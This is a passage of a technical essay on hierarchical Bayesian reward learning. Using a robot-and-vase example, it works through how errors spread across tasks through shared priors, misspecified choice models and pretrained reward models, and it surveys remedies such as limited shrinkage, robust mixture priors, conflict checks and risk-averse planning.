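Partial pooling lets one household's demonstrations fill the gaps in another's, but it also spreads errors between households. The size of this effect can be calculated with the normal model. As before, vase weights differ between households with variance 1 and a household's own reading has an error variance of 4, so the shrinkage weight $B$ is 0.8. This assumes for now that the system knows both variances. The damage then depends on whether the mistake is in one task, in every source task, or in the assumption that the tasks are exchangeable.

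### One faulty task

Ten households all have a vase weight of $-5$, and nine of them give a reading of exactly $-5$. In the tenth, a clumsy demonstrator keeps knocking the vase over. The learner mistakes this for indifference, so the reading is 0, which is 5 too high. The mean of the ten readings moves from $-5$ to $-4.5$. The estimate for each of the nine sound households becomes

$$0.2\times(-5)+0.8\times(-4.5)=-4.6,$$

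and the estimate for the faulty one becomes

$$0.2\times 0+0.8\times(-4.5)=-3.6.$$

The faulty household's estimate is now off by 1.4 instead of 5, but each of the others is off by 0.4 instead of 0. Pooling has spread the error across the households without reducing its total. Nine times 0.4 plus 1.4 is still 5, because shrinking the readings towards their own mean leaves their sum unchanged. Spreading the error cuts the sum of squared errors from 25 to 3.4, but it leaves the nine sound households worse off, since a robot in any of them will now break a vase to avoid a detour with a penalty of 4.8.

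More sound tasks dilute the fault. With one faulty task in a hundred, the mean moves by 0.05 and each sound estimate by 0.04.

More data from the faulty household has the opposite effect. Suppose the clumsy demonstrator supplies a hundred times as much data as anyone else, so the system assigns that household an error variance of 0.04. A system that weights readings by their precision gives this household about 35% of the influence on the mean. The mean moves by 1.7, and the nine sound estimates move by 1.4 each. The faulty estimate stays 4.9 too high, because the system makes only a small correction to a household with so much data.

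In practice the system also has to estimate the between-task variance, and a single faulty reading inflates it. An error of 5 in one of ten readings adds 2.5, on average, to their variance. The system attributes the increase to real differences between households, so its estimate of $\tau^2$ rises from 1 to 3.5 and $B$ falls to 0.53. The faulty household then keeps 2.6 of its error. The sound households lose only a little of the benefit of pooling. Their expected squared error rises from 0.8 to about 1.2, still far below the 4 they would have without it. (A prior with heavier tails than the normal would react less strongly to one extreme reading.)

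### The same omission in every source task

Now let the source tasks be rewards that designers wrote while testing robots in empty rooms. None of the designers thought of vases. If the system takes these rewards literally, every source task gives a vase weight of about 0, and the fitted mean is 0 too. A new household has a true weight of $-5$, and its demonstrations happen to give a reading of exactly $-5$. The estimate is

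$$0.2\times(-5)+0.8\times 0=-1.$$

Adding source tasks makes the system more confident without reducing this error, because every task contains it. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{5/n}$ for $n$ tasks, or 0.71 with ten and 0.22 with a hundred. A 95% interval would place the mean within 1.4 of zero with ten tasks and within 0.44 with a hundred, but the true mean is $-5$. A full Bayesian system, which allows for uncertainty about the mean, does worse as source tasks accumulate, with its estimate for the new household going from $-1.36$ after ten tasks to $-1.04$ after a hundred.

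An error that adds the same amount to every reading does not change the between-task variance, which depends only on the differences between tasks, so the variance cannot reveal it. If the omission also erases real differences, because every designer wrote exactly zero, the estimated variance drops towards zero. An empirical Bayes system would then set $B$ to 1 and ignore the new household's data.

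With $\tau^2$ fixed at 1, data from the new household correct the estimate, but slowly. The table assumes that each reading is exactly $-5$.

| Readings from the new household | $B$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| 16 | 0.2 | −4.0 |
| 36 | 0.1 | −4.5 |
| Any number, all from rooms without a vase | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the serious one, and it is the empty-room problem again.

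### An unusual task

Pooling can also do harm when every reading is accurate. Suppose a robot learns from ordinary homes, where the vase weight averages $-5$, then works in a museum, where it is $-15$. A correct reading of $-15$ gives an estimate of $0.2\times(-15)+0.8\times(-5)=-7$, so the robot would break an exhibit to avoid a detour with a penalty of 8. The prior is accurate for homes, but the museum task is outside the population it describes.

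The museum can also distort the estimates for homes. If the museum is one of ten source tasks and the other nine are homes at $-5$, the mean moves to $-6$, and a home with a correct reading of $-5$ gets an estimate of $-5.8$.

The system cannot distinguish an unusual household from a faulty reading using the readings alone. A reading of $-15$ could come from a museum or from an ordinary home with a broken sensor, and the formula returns $-7$ for both. This pull towards the mean improves the estimate for the ordinary home but worsens it for the museum. A reading of $-5$ when the fitted mean is 0 could mean that this household is exceptionally careful, or that every earlier task left vases out. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing where the data came from or collecting more.

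### The cost of acting on a wrong prior

A wrong estimate does damage only through the actions it leads to. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) bound that damage in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*. Their system makes $H$ choices within one task and observes a reward after each one. It uses Thompson sampling, so at every step it draws one possible world from its posterior and takes the action that would be best in that world.

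Let $P$ be the distribution that tasks really come from and $P'$ the prior the system uses. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $P'$ give to the same event. If the average rewards of the available actions never differ by more than $L$ within a task, the wrong prior changes the expected total reward by at most

$$2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,P')\cdot L.$$

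The square of $H$ comes from two effects. At each step, the wrong prior changes the action with probability at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}$ on average, no matter how much data the system has seen, so the chance that the two runs differ anywhere over $H$ steps is at most $2H\,\mathrm{TV}$. Once they differ, the system may lose up to $L$ on each of $H$ steps.

With ten steps, $L=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the limit is 2, while the largest possible loss is 10. The formula is informative only while the distance is below $1/(2H)$, which is 0.05 for ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues also constructed pairs of priors, with far more actions than steps, for which the loss is about a quarter of the limit, so no general theorem can remove the dependence on $H^2$.

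The errors in the vase example are large by this standard. One faulty task in ten shifts the mean of a prior with variance 1 by 0.5. The distance between the shifted and correct priors is then about 0.20, so the bound is informative for at most two steps. When every source task omits the vase, the prior is centred on 0 instead of $-5$ and the distance is 0.99, so the bound does not limit the loss.

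The theorem also assumes that the system sees real rewards as it acts. This assumption fits a news website, one of the paper's examples, because the system can see whether each visitor clicks. A robot that learns from demonstrations does not see rewards. It can break vases repeatedly without observing a reward of $-5$, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

Simchowitz and colleagues also show that a system can learn a good prior from earlier tasks. For the families of priors they study, the number of tasks needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target distance, so halving that distance takes four times as many tasks. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, learning the prior's mean soon beat using a fixed wrong prior, and learning how the actions' rewards were correlated helped further. But these results require that the earlier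 tasks come from the same distribution as the later ones and that their observed rewards are genuine, and neither condition would hold if a hundred designers had all forgotten about vases.

### A common wish or a common mistake

An omission by designers is easy to imagine and look for, but a shared error in people's behaviour is harder to recognise because it looks just like a shared preference.

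Suppose that people in every household carry their shopping past a vase in a narrow passage, which saves them 0.2 compared with going round. They knock the vase over on one trip in ten but believe they do so on one in a hundred. With a vase weight of $-5$, they expect to lose 0.05 per trip and so use the passage, though the real expected loss is 0.5. A learner that assumes they know the odds will conclude that a tenth of the weight's magnitude is less than 0.2, so the weight cannot be below $-2$. Ten thousand households with the same false belief would all support this conclusion. The false belief has the same effect on the shared prior as the designers' omission.

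*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. It describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer who sees the behaviour $\pi$ knows only that $p(R)=\pi$. For every reward, some planner satisfies this equation, namely one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward until the observer assumes something about the planner.

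They give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to someone who walks round a vase, they are:

- The person wants nothing and would walk round whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each move they actually make and 0 for any other, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
- The person loses 1 for each move they actually make, and always takes the smallest immediate reward.

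Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual preference for simpler explanations does not rule out these absurd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so any correct explanation must contain that behaviour. The absurd explanations contain little else, so no correct explanation can be much shorter than they are. A sensible explanation also has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account would have to include that.

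In their most troubling example, a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the behaviour, but so does $-R$ with a planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. The second description is hardly any longer. Under the exponential choice rule with skill parameter $\alpha$, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $\exp(\alpha\,w\cdot\phi)$, which stays the same if $\alpha$ and $w$ both change sign. A population of skilled people who dislike broken vases would therefore produce the same demonstrations as a population who love them but always act against that preference.

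Watching more tasks does not resolve this ambiguity, because the two explanations predict the same behavior in every room. Amin and Singh described a different ambiguity, which observations in other environments can reduce. The possible loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result of Everitt and colleagues (2017) to show that, whatever an uninformed machine does, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the worst shortfall possible.

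Parts of the argument are less firm than the theorem about planners. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation would be the shortest in a suitably chosen language. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, but their definition of "reasonable" depends on a threshold that has to be picked by intuition. They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex, citing the difficulty of describing human biases and the fact that people of different cultures judge the same actions differently.

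In practice, everyone who runs IRL makes assumptions about the planner. Requiring $\alpha$ to be positive is enough to exclude the population of perverse vase-lovers. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They call such commitments normative assumptions, and argue that people must already share some, since they often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person is being irrational. A hierarchical model therefore has to get the distinction between preferences and mistakes from its choice model or hyperprior, because demonstrations from more households cannot supply it.

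Bias can also reveal a reward that rational behavior would hide. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a hole near two possible rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But if the learner doesn't know that the person is an optimist, it may wrongly infer that they don't mind falling into the hole.

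### Learning the bias from many tasks

If people make the same kind of mistake in every task, a system could try to learn that mistake as the part the tasks share. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar environments, while the reward changes from task to task. They represented the planner with a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the same gradient methods can fit the planner to known rewards or fit an unknown reward to the observed policy.

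Shah and colleagues needed a second assumption, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give, and they tried two alternatives. In the first, the system is given the true rewards for some tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards for the rest. In the second, it is given no rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate an optimal planner on simulated tasks, then uses the network to infer rewards, and finally adjusts the planner and rewards together.

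The experiments used random 14-by-14 grids with a reward or penalty on seven squares, and 8,000 demonstrated policies. The simulated demonstrators included some that gave in to nearby temptations, some that planned only a few steps ahead, and some that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would lead. With an optimal demonstrator and a noisy version of each, there were twelve in all. The table shows how much of the best possible reward an agent earned when it planned with the inferred rewards. All four columns use the same kind of network.

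| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisily rational | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Noisy but otherwise rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy, gives in to temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but assuming optimality did slightly better for the overconfident demonstrator. Shah and colleagues think this is because such a demonstrator still ends up at the best square, and knowing that square's location is enough to do well.

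Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the share of reward fell from 86.4% to 2.6%. Yet the version without this training predicted behaviour better. For an optimal demonstrator in grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the training. It had found a planner and a reward that together explained the actions very well, but the reward was useless on its own. Good predictions of what people do are therefore no evidence that a learned reward describes what they want.

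Shah and colleagues concluded that the accuracy lost by using a neural planner instead of an exact one outweighed the benefit of learning biases. With an optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum when the planner was exact, compared with 86.9% when the network learned the planner from known rewards. Their fuller results are more favourable to learning than this conclusion. The exact planner did better for all six demonstrators without noise, but it fell below 10% of the maximum for two of the noisy ones and averaged 71.9% over all twelve. The better approach depends on how likely the fixed assumption is to be badly wrong.

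All the demonstrators were simulated, and each had a single consistent bias. Shah and colleagues call the assumption of one bias across many tasks very strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different situations. Someone who underestimates the risk to vases might overestimate the risk to children. A system that learned its planner from one kind of task would then misinterpret behavior in the other, so exchangeability can fail for biases as it can for rewards.

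### Which wrong choice models do harm

Most systems fix the choice model in advance. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in that model are harmless. In their setup, a learner with unlimited data assumes the choice model $f$, but the person follows $g$. The learner infers a reward $\hat R$ that explains the behaviour under $f$, so that $f(\hat R)=g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward. The error is harmless if $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as $R^*$ or, under a stricter definition, if it ranks all policies in the same order.

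| Assumed model | Harmless errors for the optimal policies | Harmless errors for the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The person acts optimally | None | None |
| Exponential choice between actions | Any, if the best actions in each state are still the most likely | Wrong skill level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

Maximum causal entropy extends Ziebart and colleagues' model to environments with random outcomes. The middle row is fairly reassuring, because a demonstrator who usually walks around the vase but breaks it by mistake on 27% of trips causes no lasting error in a learner that assumes exponential choice. The people in the narrow passage do cause lasting error, because their most frequent action is the worse one.

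None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank policies the same way. They prove that if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, however small, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible. In 2022, they had expected nearly correct values to lead to nearly correct rewards, but left the question for later work. In the 2024 paper, they also cannot guarantee an error below 1 when the observed policy has small errors, which any finite sample will contain.

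The discount factor shows how a tiny mistake can have such a large effect. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state. For someone with discount factor $\gamma$, adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of each step does not change which policies are better, because the added terms cancel as they do in PEMIRL's reward. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and the person's is really 0.94. Let $\Phi$ be 1,000 when the vase is broken and 0 otherwise. Under the learner's assumption, a reward $R$ and the altered reward $R+0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ lead to the same behaviour. But

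$$0.95\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[0.94\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in brackets makes no difference to the person. The remaining term is a bonus of 10 for every step that ends with the vase broken. The learner could return either reward, and one of them would lead the person to smash the vase.

These are worst cases, and the example depends on an extremely large $\Phi$. A prior that gives almost no probability to rewards of that size would rule it out. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still included. Their earlier paper has a simple guarantee of this kind. If the true reward belongs to some set with probability $1-\delta$, the learner always picks a reward from that set when one fits, and the error in the choice model is harmless within the set, then the learned reward is equivalent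 to the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A shared prior could supply such a set, which is an argument for learning one. But the system interprets the source tasks through the same choice model, and if that model is wrong in the same way each time, the prior may concentrate on a set that excludes the truth. In the narrow passage, every household appears to have a vase weight above $-2$, so a prior learned from them would give the true value of $-5$ a very low probability. Skalse and Abate recommend combining demonstrations with other kinds of data, which helps here only if those data do not share the error.

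### Values inherited from a pretrained model

Reward models for language models have a shared prior that nobody set out to learn from users. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on people's comparisons of answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined how much of the starting model remains after fine-tuning. They asked ten leading open-weight reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and some on Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", in 54 variations. They then recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

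They then used a list that psychologists had validated to compare agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), with communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The ten highest-scoring answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models. The pattern reversed when the questions asked for the worst thing instead, so it is unlikely that the models simply favour familiar words.

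The same tilt appears before any training on comparisons. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small Gemma and Llama models give to the words, both before and after the models learned to follow instructions. They also compared 21 pairs of models of various sizes, each with one model from each family. In all 21, "Freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model and "Love" of the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

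Since the ten public reward models differed in other ways too, the team trained their own from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early, then held steady from about a third of the way through training. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to offset most of it. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after 100,000 comparisons.

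Christian and colleagues also plotted two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still showed a striking gap. That team's training method is designed to preserve some of the original model's language abilities, and it may preserve the model's values as well. The figure therefore doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few to close the gap with ordinary training.

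The study measures differences between models, so it can't show whether Gemma or Llama is closer to the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. But two models that rank the same answers differently can't both match the same group exactly. The evidence comes mainly from one-word answers and a few broad dimensions of value, and the study's own training runs used small models.

Even so, personalised reward models may have too little data to correct a tilt in the starting model. A new user typically provides between four and fifty comparisons, while offsetting the tilt in these experiments took about 100,000. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a personal comparison usually changes only a few weights, but changing so few weights also limits what it can correct. Meta Reward Modeling, for example, takes its description of each answer from an existing reward model and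 leaves it fixed. If that description already favours communion over agency, every user starts with the same tilt, and agreement between users' estimates will not be evidence that the users themselves have that preference.

Christian and colleagues changed the starting point and kept the comparisons the same, which is a clean way to trace an error that reaches everyone at once. Shah and colleagues gave every task in a run the same bias, and Simchowitz and colleagues gave their system a wrong prior directly. None of the three studies reports planting an error in one task and measuring its effect on the others, so the figures of 0.4 and 1.4 rest on the normal model alone. A simple simulation could test how such an error spreads by corrupting one household's demonstrations, varying the size of the error and the amount of data behind it, refitting the model, and recording the return lost in every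 other household and in a new one. This test would be most useful for neural networks, where no shrinkage formula predicts the result and where average-gradient pre-training caused negative transfer even without a planted error.

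## Detecting and limiting harmful transfer

Pulling estimates towards the shared mean corrects the estimate for a clumsy household, but it also moves a museum's vase weight from $-15$ to $-7$. Some remedies limit this pull, while others detect when a task's own data disagree with the shared prior. They all compare one body of evidence with another, so they can only catch errors that make the two differ.

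### Capping the pull

In the early 1970s, Efron and Morris pointed out that the usual Bayes estimate does badly when the true value is far from the prior mean. They proposed a compromise called a limited-translation estimator, which shrinks each reading as usual but never moves it by more than a set number of standard errors. In the vase example, a single reading has a standard error of 2, so capping the shift at one standard error makes the museum's estimate $-13$ instead of $-7$.

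Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried this on the 18 baseball players. Ordinary shrinkage, with a weight of 0.79 on the group mean, cut the total squared prediction error from 17.56 to 5.01. But it did badly for Roberto Clemente, whose earlier seasons had shown he was an exceptional hitter. He batted .400 in his first 45 at-bats and .346 afterwards, but the shrinkage estimate was .290. Capping the shrinkage at 0.68 standard errors raised the estimate to .351. In theory, this cap lowers the worst expected squared error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52, on a scale where using the player's own average gives 1. It also keeps 80% of the reduction in error from shrinkage.

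The cap worsened the prediction for another player, Munson, who started at .178 and then batted .316. Ordinary shrinkage gave .244, but the capped estimate was .218 because the cap kept the estimate closer to his bad start. Likewise, if a broken sensor in an ordinary home read $-15$, the capped estimate would be $-13$.

A cap therefore protects unusual tasks at the expense of tasks with faulty readings. It does nothing for the nine sound households whose estimates moved by 0.4 because of one clumsy demonstrator, since 0.4 is well below the cap. In an empty room the standard error is infinite, so there is no limit on the pull at all. (A reward usually has many weights, and Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester (2009), in *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators*, extend the method to vectors.)

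### Priors with heavier tails

A different prior can produce a similar limit without an explicit cap. Under a normal prior with variance 1, a weight ten units from the mean is practically impossible, so one reading cannot make it plausible. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) compares the normal with two priors that give extreme values more probability, the double exponential and the Cauchy. The table applies all three priors, each centred on $-5$ and with the same quartiles, to the museum's reading of $-15$.

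| Prior | Estimate | Pull as the reading moves further from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −7.0 | Keeps growing |
| Double exponential | −10.9 | Levels off |
| Cauchy | −14.1 | Fades away |

A wider normal prior would not solve the problem, because it would reduce the pull by the same proportion for every household, including the ordinary ones that benefit from being pulled. On the baseball data, Pericchi and Perez's heavy-tailed models had smaller squared errors than ordinary shrinkage. Their 80% prediction intervals also included Clemente's later average, which the normal model's interval did not.

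Heavy tails can also protect the shared mean from one faulty source task, because the model can treat an extreme value as an exception instead of moving the mean towards it. However, the proofs cover fairly simple models. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, warn that the results "do not begin to address" models as complex as those in routine use, and a neural reward network is more complex still.

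### Mixing in a vague prior

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they use data from earlier clinical trials. Earlier control groups show how patients fare without the new drug, so a new trial needs fewer control patients, but its patients may differ from the earlier ones. *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) combines the prior learned from earlier trials with a vague one. If the new data conflict with the learned prior, the vague prior gets more weight.

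Take the designers who all forgot about vases. Their rewards produce a shared prior of $N(0,1)$, although the new household's true weight is $-5$. Suppose the system gives this prior a probability of 90% and a vague prior, $N(0,100)$, the remaining 10%. After seeing data with average $\bar y$, the probability of the vague prior becomes

$$\varepsilon'=\frac{0.1\,f_V(\bar y)}{0.1\,f_V(\bar y)+0.9\,f_S(\bar y)},$$

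where $f_V$ and $f_S$ are the probability densities of that average under the vague and shared priors. For $n$ readings with error variance 4, these are normal densities with mean 0 and variances $100+4/n$ and $1+4/n$.

One reading of $-5$ has a density of 0.035 under the vague prior and 0.015 under the shared one, so the vague prior's probability rises to 21%. The estimate is $-4.81$ under the vague prior and $-1$ under the shared one, and averaging the two, weighted by each prior's probability, gives $-1.79$.

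| Readings averaging −5 | Probability of the vague prior | Estimate with the mixture | Estimate with $N(0,1)$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21% | −1.79 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 88% | −4.65 | −2.5 |

The mixture nearly removes the error that came from the designers when there are four readings, but leaves most of it when there is only one. *WOW* (2025), a paper on borrowing data between trials, similarly warns that methods with adaptive weights can still borrow too much when old and new data conflict. With no readings, the estimate stays at 0, but the variance is 10.9 instead of 1. The larger variance does not help a robot that plans with the mean alone, but a more cautious planner can use it.

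The vague prior should not be too wide, because a very wide prior spreads its probability so thinly that every particular reading becomes improbable under it. If its variance were a million and its probability still 10%, four readings of $-5$ would give an estimate of only $-2.69$. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example, a hypothetical trial in which a nearly flat vague prior never gained any influence, however badly the old and new data disagreed.

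They recommend choosing the width and the probability together, because many combinations lead to nearly the same conclusions. In the vase example, raising the million-variance prior's probability to 92% brings the estimate back to about $-4.7$. Ratta and colleagues show that a wide prior chosen this way has advantages in trials, where its centre then hardly matters. But trials collect data on their own control patients, while a robot may have no readings of the vase weight. Before any readings, the mixture with the wide prior would have a variance above 900,000, compared with 10.9 for the original mixture. Two mixtures that give similar estimates once there are data can therefore lead to very different behaviour when the robot has seen only an empty room.

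### A separate setting for each feature

A mixture over the whole reward can discard the parts of a shared prior that are right. Suppose the shared prior is right about stairs but wrong about vases, and the system must accept or reject it as a whole. After four readings of the vase weight, the probability that the shared prior is wrong rises to 88% for stairs too. If the shared and vague priors for the stair weight have the same centre and variances of 1 and 100, the variance of the stair weight rises from 10.9 to about 88, although the robot has learned nothing new about stairs.

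*Bayesian leveraging of historical control data for a clinical trial* (2019) describes a more selective method, which divides the follow-up period after treatment into intervals and gives each interval its own between-trial variance and mixture probability. A reward model could do the same for each feature, such as lava and gold in Gleave and Habryka's grid, if it had enough tasks to estimate the separate variances. But with separate settings, a conflict over vases would not raise doubts about glasses, even if the designers probably forgot both.

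### Checking for conflict

A conflict check measures how surprising a task's data would be if the shared prior were right. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, compare the data with the distribution that the prior predicts for them. With normal distributions, the probability of an average at least as far from the prior mean $\mu$ as the observed one is

$$p=2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\bar y-\mu|}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n}}\right)\right],$$

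where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the forgotten vases, $p$ is 0.025 after one reading of $-5$ and 0.0004 after four.

A small $p$ can mean that the task is unusual, that its data are faulty or that the shared prior is wrong, but it does not show which. It can also arise by chance, and about five in a hundred ordinary homes would have a $p$ below 0.05 for that reason alone. Novartis' *Robust borrowing in the meta-analytic combined approach* describes conflict as a matter of degree, with no clear point at which a diagnosis is justified. A large $p$ is not reassuring if the prior is very wide or the task has hardly any data, because almost no result would then be surprising, and with no data at all $p$ is 1.

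The check must also test each task against a prior fitted only to the other tasks. Suppose one of the ten households has a reading of 0 from a clumsy demonstrator, and the others have readings around $-5$. Including the faulty reading when fitting the prior moves the mean to $-4.5$ and raises the estimated between-task variance from 1 to 3.5, which gives the faulty household a $p$ of about 0.10. Fitting the prior to the other nine households gives a $p$ of 0.034, even after allowing for uncertainty about their mean.

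*Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) extends this leave-one-out comparison with statistics that target particular ways the model can be wrong. In simulations, the method detects inconsistent groups. The paper also applies it to a model of influenza severity. The evidence for these checks, like the evidence above for caps, heavy tails and mixtures, therefore comes from outside reward learning.

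### Comparing with a reward learned from scratch

Reward-learning researchers regularly test directly for negative transfer by comparing a pooled reward with one learned from the task's own data. In Xu and colleagues' house experiments, average-gradient pre-training did worse than starting from scratch. In Tran and colleagues' 2026 simulation of four rooms, clustering also did worse than learning each task alone, but the shared basis did better. The harm therefore came from the form of sharing rather than sharing itself.

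Outside a simulator, nobody knows the true reward, so the comparison has to use held-out demonstrations. Suppose a household supplies two readings, one for the estimate and one for testing. In the museum, the pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 68 on the test reading, compared with 8 without pooling, so the harm is easy to see. In the home with plastic vases and a true weight of $-1$, the error is 14.4 with pooling and 8 without, a difference that one test reading would often be too noisy to show.

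As in MandRIL's training, the held-out demonstrations must include situations where the feature affects behaviour. In an empty room, a prior with the wrong vase weight may even predict behaviour better than one with the right weight, if its other weights are more accurate.

### When every task has the same error

All of these methods can detect the designers' omission if the new household's own data are sound. They fail if the new data contain the same error. Suppose every reading is too high by $c$. The difference between the new household's reading and the average of the others, leaving out random noise, is

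$$(w_{\text{new}}+c)-(\bar w+c)=w_{\text{new}}-\bar w.$$

Leave-one-out checks find no conflict because the error has cancelled, and the reward learned from scratch is wrong by the same amount as the pooled one. The mixture shifts weight to the wrong prior, since a single reading of 0 reduces the vague prior's probability from 10% to 2.4%.

To find the error, we need evidence with a different source of error. In the narrow passage, people underestimated how often they would knock over the vase, so their behaviour implied a vase weight above $-2$. If the vase instead stands where anyone who walks through is certain to break it, the false belief about the odds no longer matters. Someone with a true weight of $-5$ will then take a detour that lowers their reward by 4, which contradicts the earlier estimate. A learner that can choose its tasks, as in Amin and colleagues' binary search, could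 set up this situation.

Direct questions can do the same, such as asking how much farther someone would walk to avoid certainly breaking the vase. People may exaggerate how careful they are when asked, but that is a different mistake from misjudging the odds in a passage. The two sources will therefore probably disagree, which would show that at least one is wrong, though not which.

An open question such as "What should the robot avoid?" is less useful, because people can forget to mention vases, just as designers can when writing a reward. Question designers should look for features that never affected choices in the source tasks, much as in Tran and colleagues' coverage condition, and ask about those features by name.

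The hyperprior can also supply independent evidence. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes separate checks for each level of a hierarchical prior. Suppose the hyperprior, written before seeing any data, puts the typical vase weight at about $-8$, with a standard deviation of 2. If a hundred designed rewards then give vases an average weight of 0, the top-level check gives a $p$-value of about 0.00007, even though the designers agree with one another. This works only if the person who wrote the hyperprior thought to include vases.

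### Acting cautiously

A robot can also allow for undetected errors by using risk-averse planning, which gives more weight to the possible reward functions under which a plan would turn out badly. Planning with the mean reward ignores uncertainty about the reward, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note.

One common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) applies it to a posterior over rewards learned from demonstrations. The method samples reward functions from the posterior and looks for the policy with the best CVaR. With 100 samples and a share of 5%, it maximises the average return over the five samples under which the policy does worst. Those five can change with the policy, but linear programming can still solve the problem. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization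 for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the idea to policies trained by gradient steps.

Suppose a robot with the forgetful designers' shared prior has seen only an empty room and then encounters a vase. The table shows the most reward it would give up by taking a detour to avoid breaking the vase.

| Prior for the vase weight | Planning with the mean | Planning for the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$ | 0 | 2.1 |
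| 90% $N(0,1)$, 10% $N(0,100)$ | 0 | 8.3 |

If the true weight is $-5$ and the detour reduces reward by 3, only the robot with both the mixture and the cautious planner spares the vase. Caution adds little if the prior is confidently wrong, and a vague alternative doesn't help here unless the planner takes account of it.

When the shared prior is right and vases don't matter, the cautious robot loses 3 units of reward on every trip for no benefit. A robot that maximized average reward should take the detour only if the true weight has more than a 60% chance of being $-5$ rather than 0. The vague prior has a probability of only 10% in the mixture, so the detour is hard to justify unless a broken vase is worse than the reward scale suggests, for example because nobody can replace it. The result also depends on how cautious the planner is. Planning for the worst 10% instead of the worst 5% lowers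 the longest acceptable detour from 8.3 to about 5.

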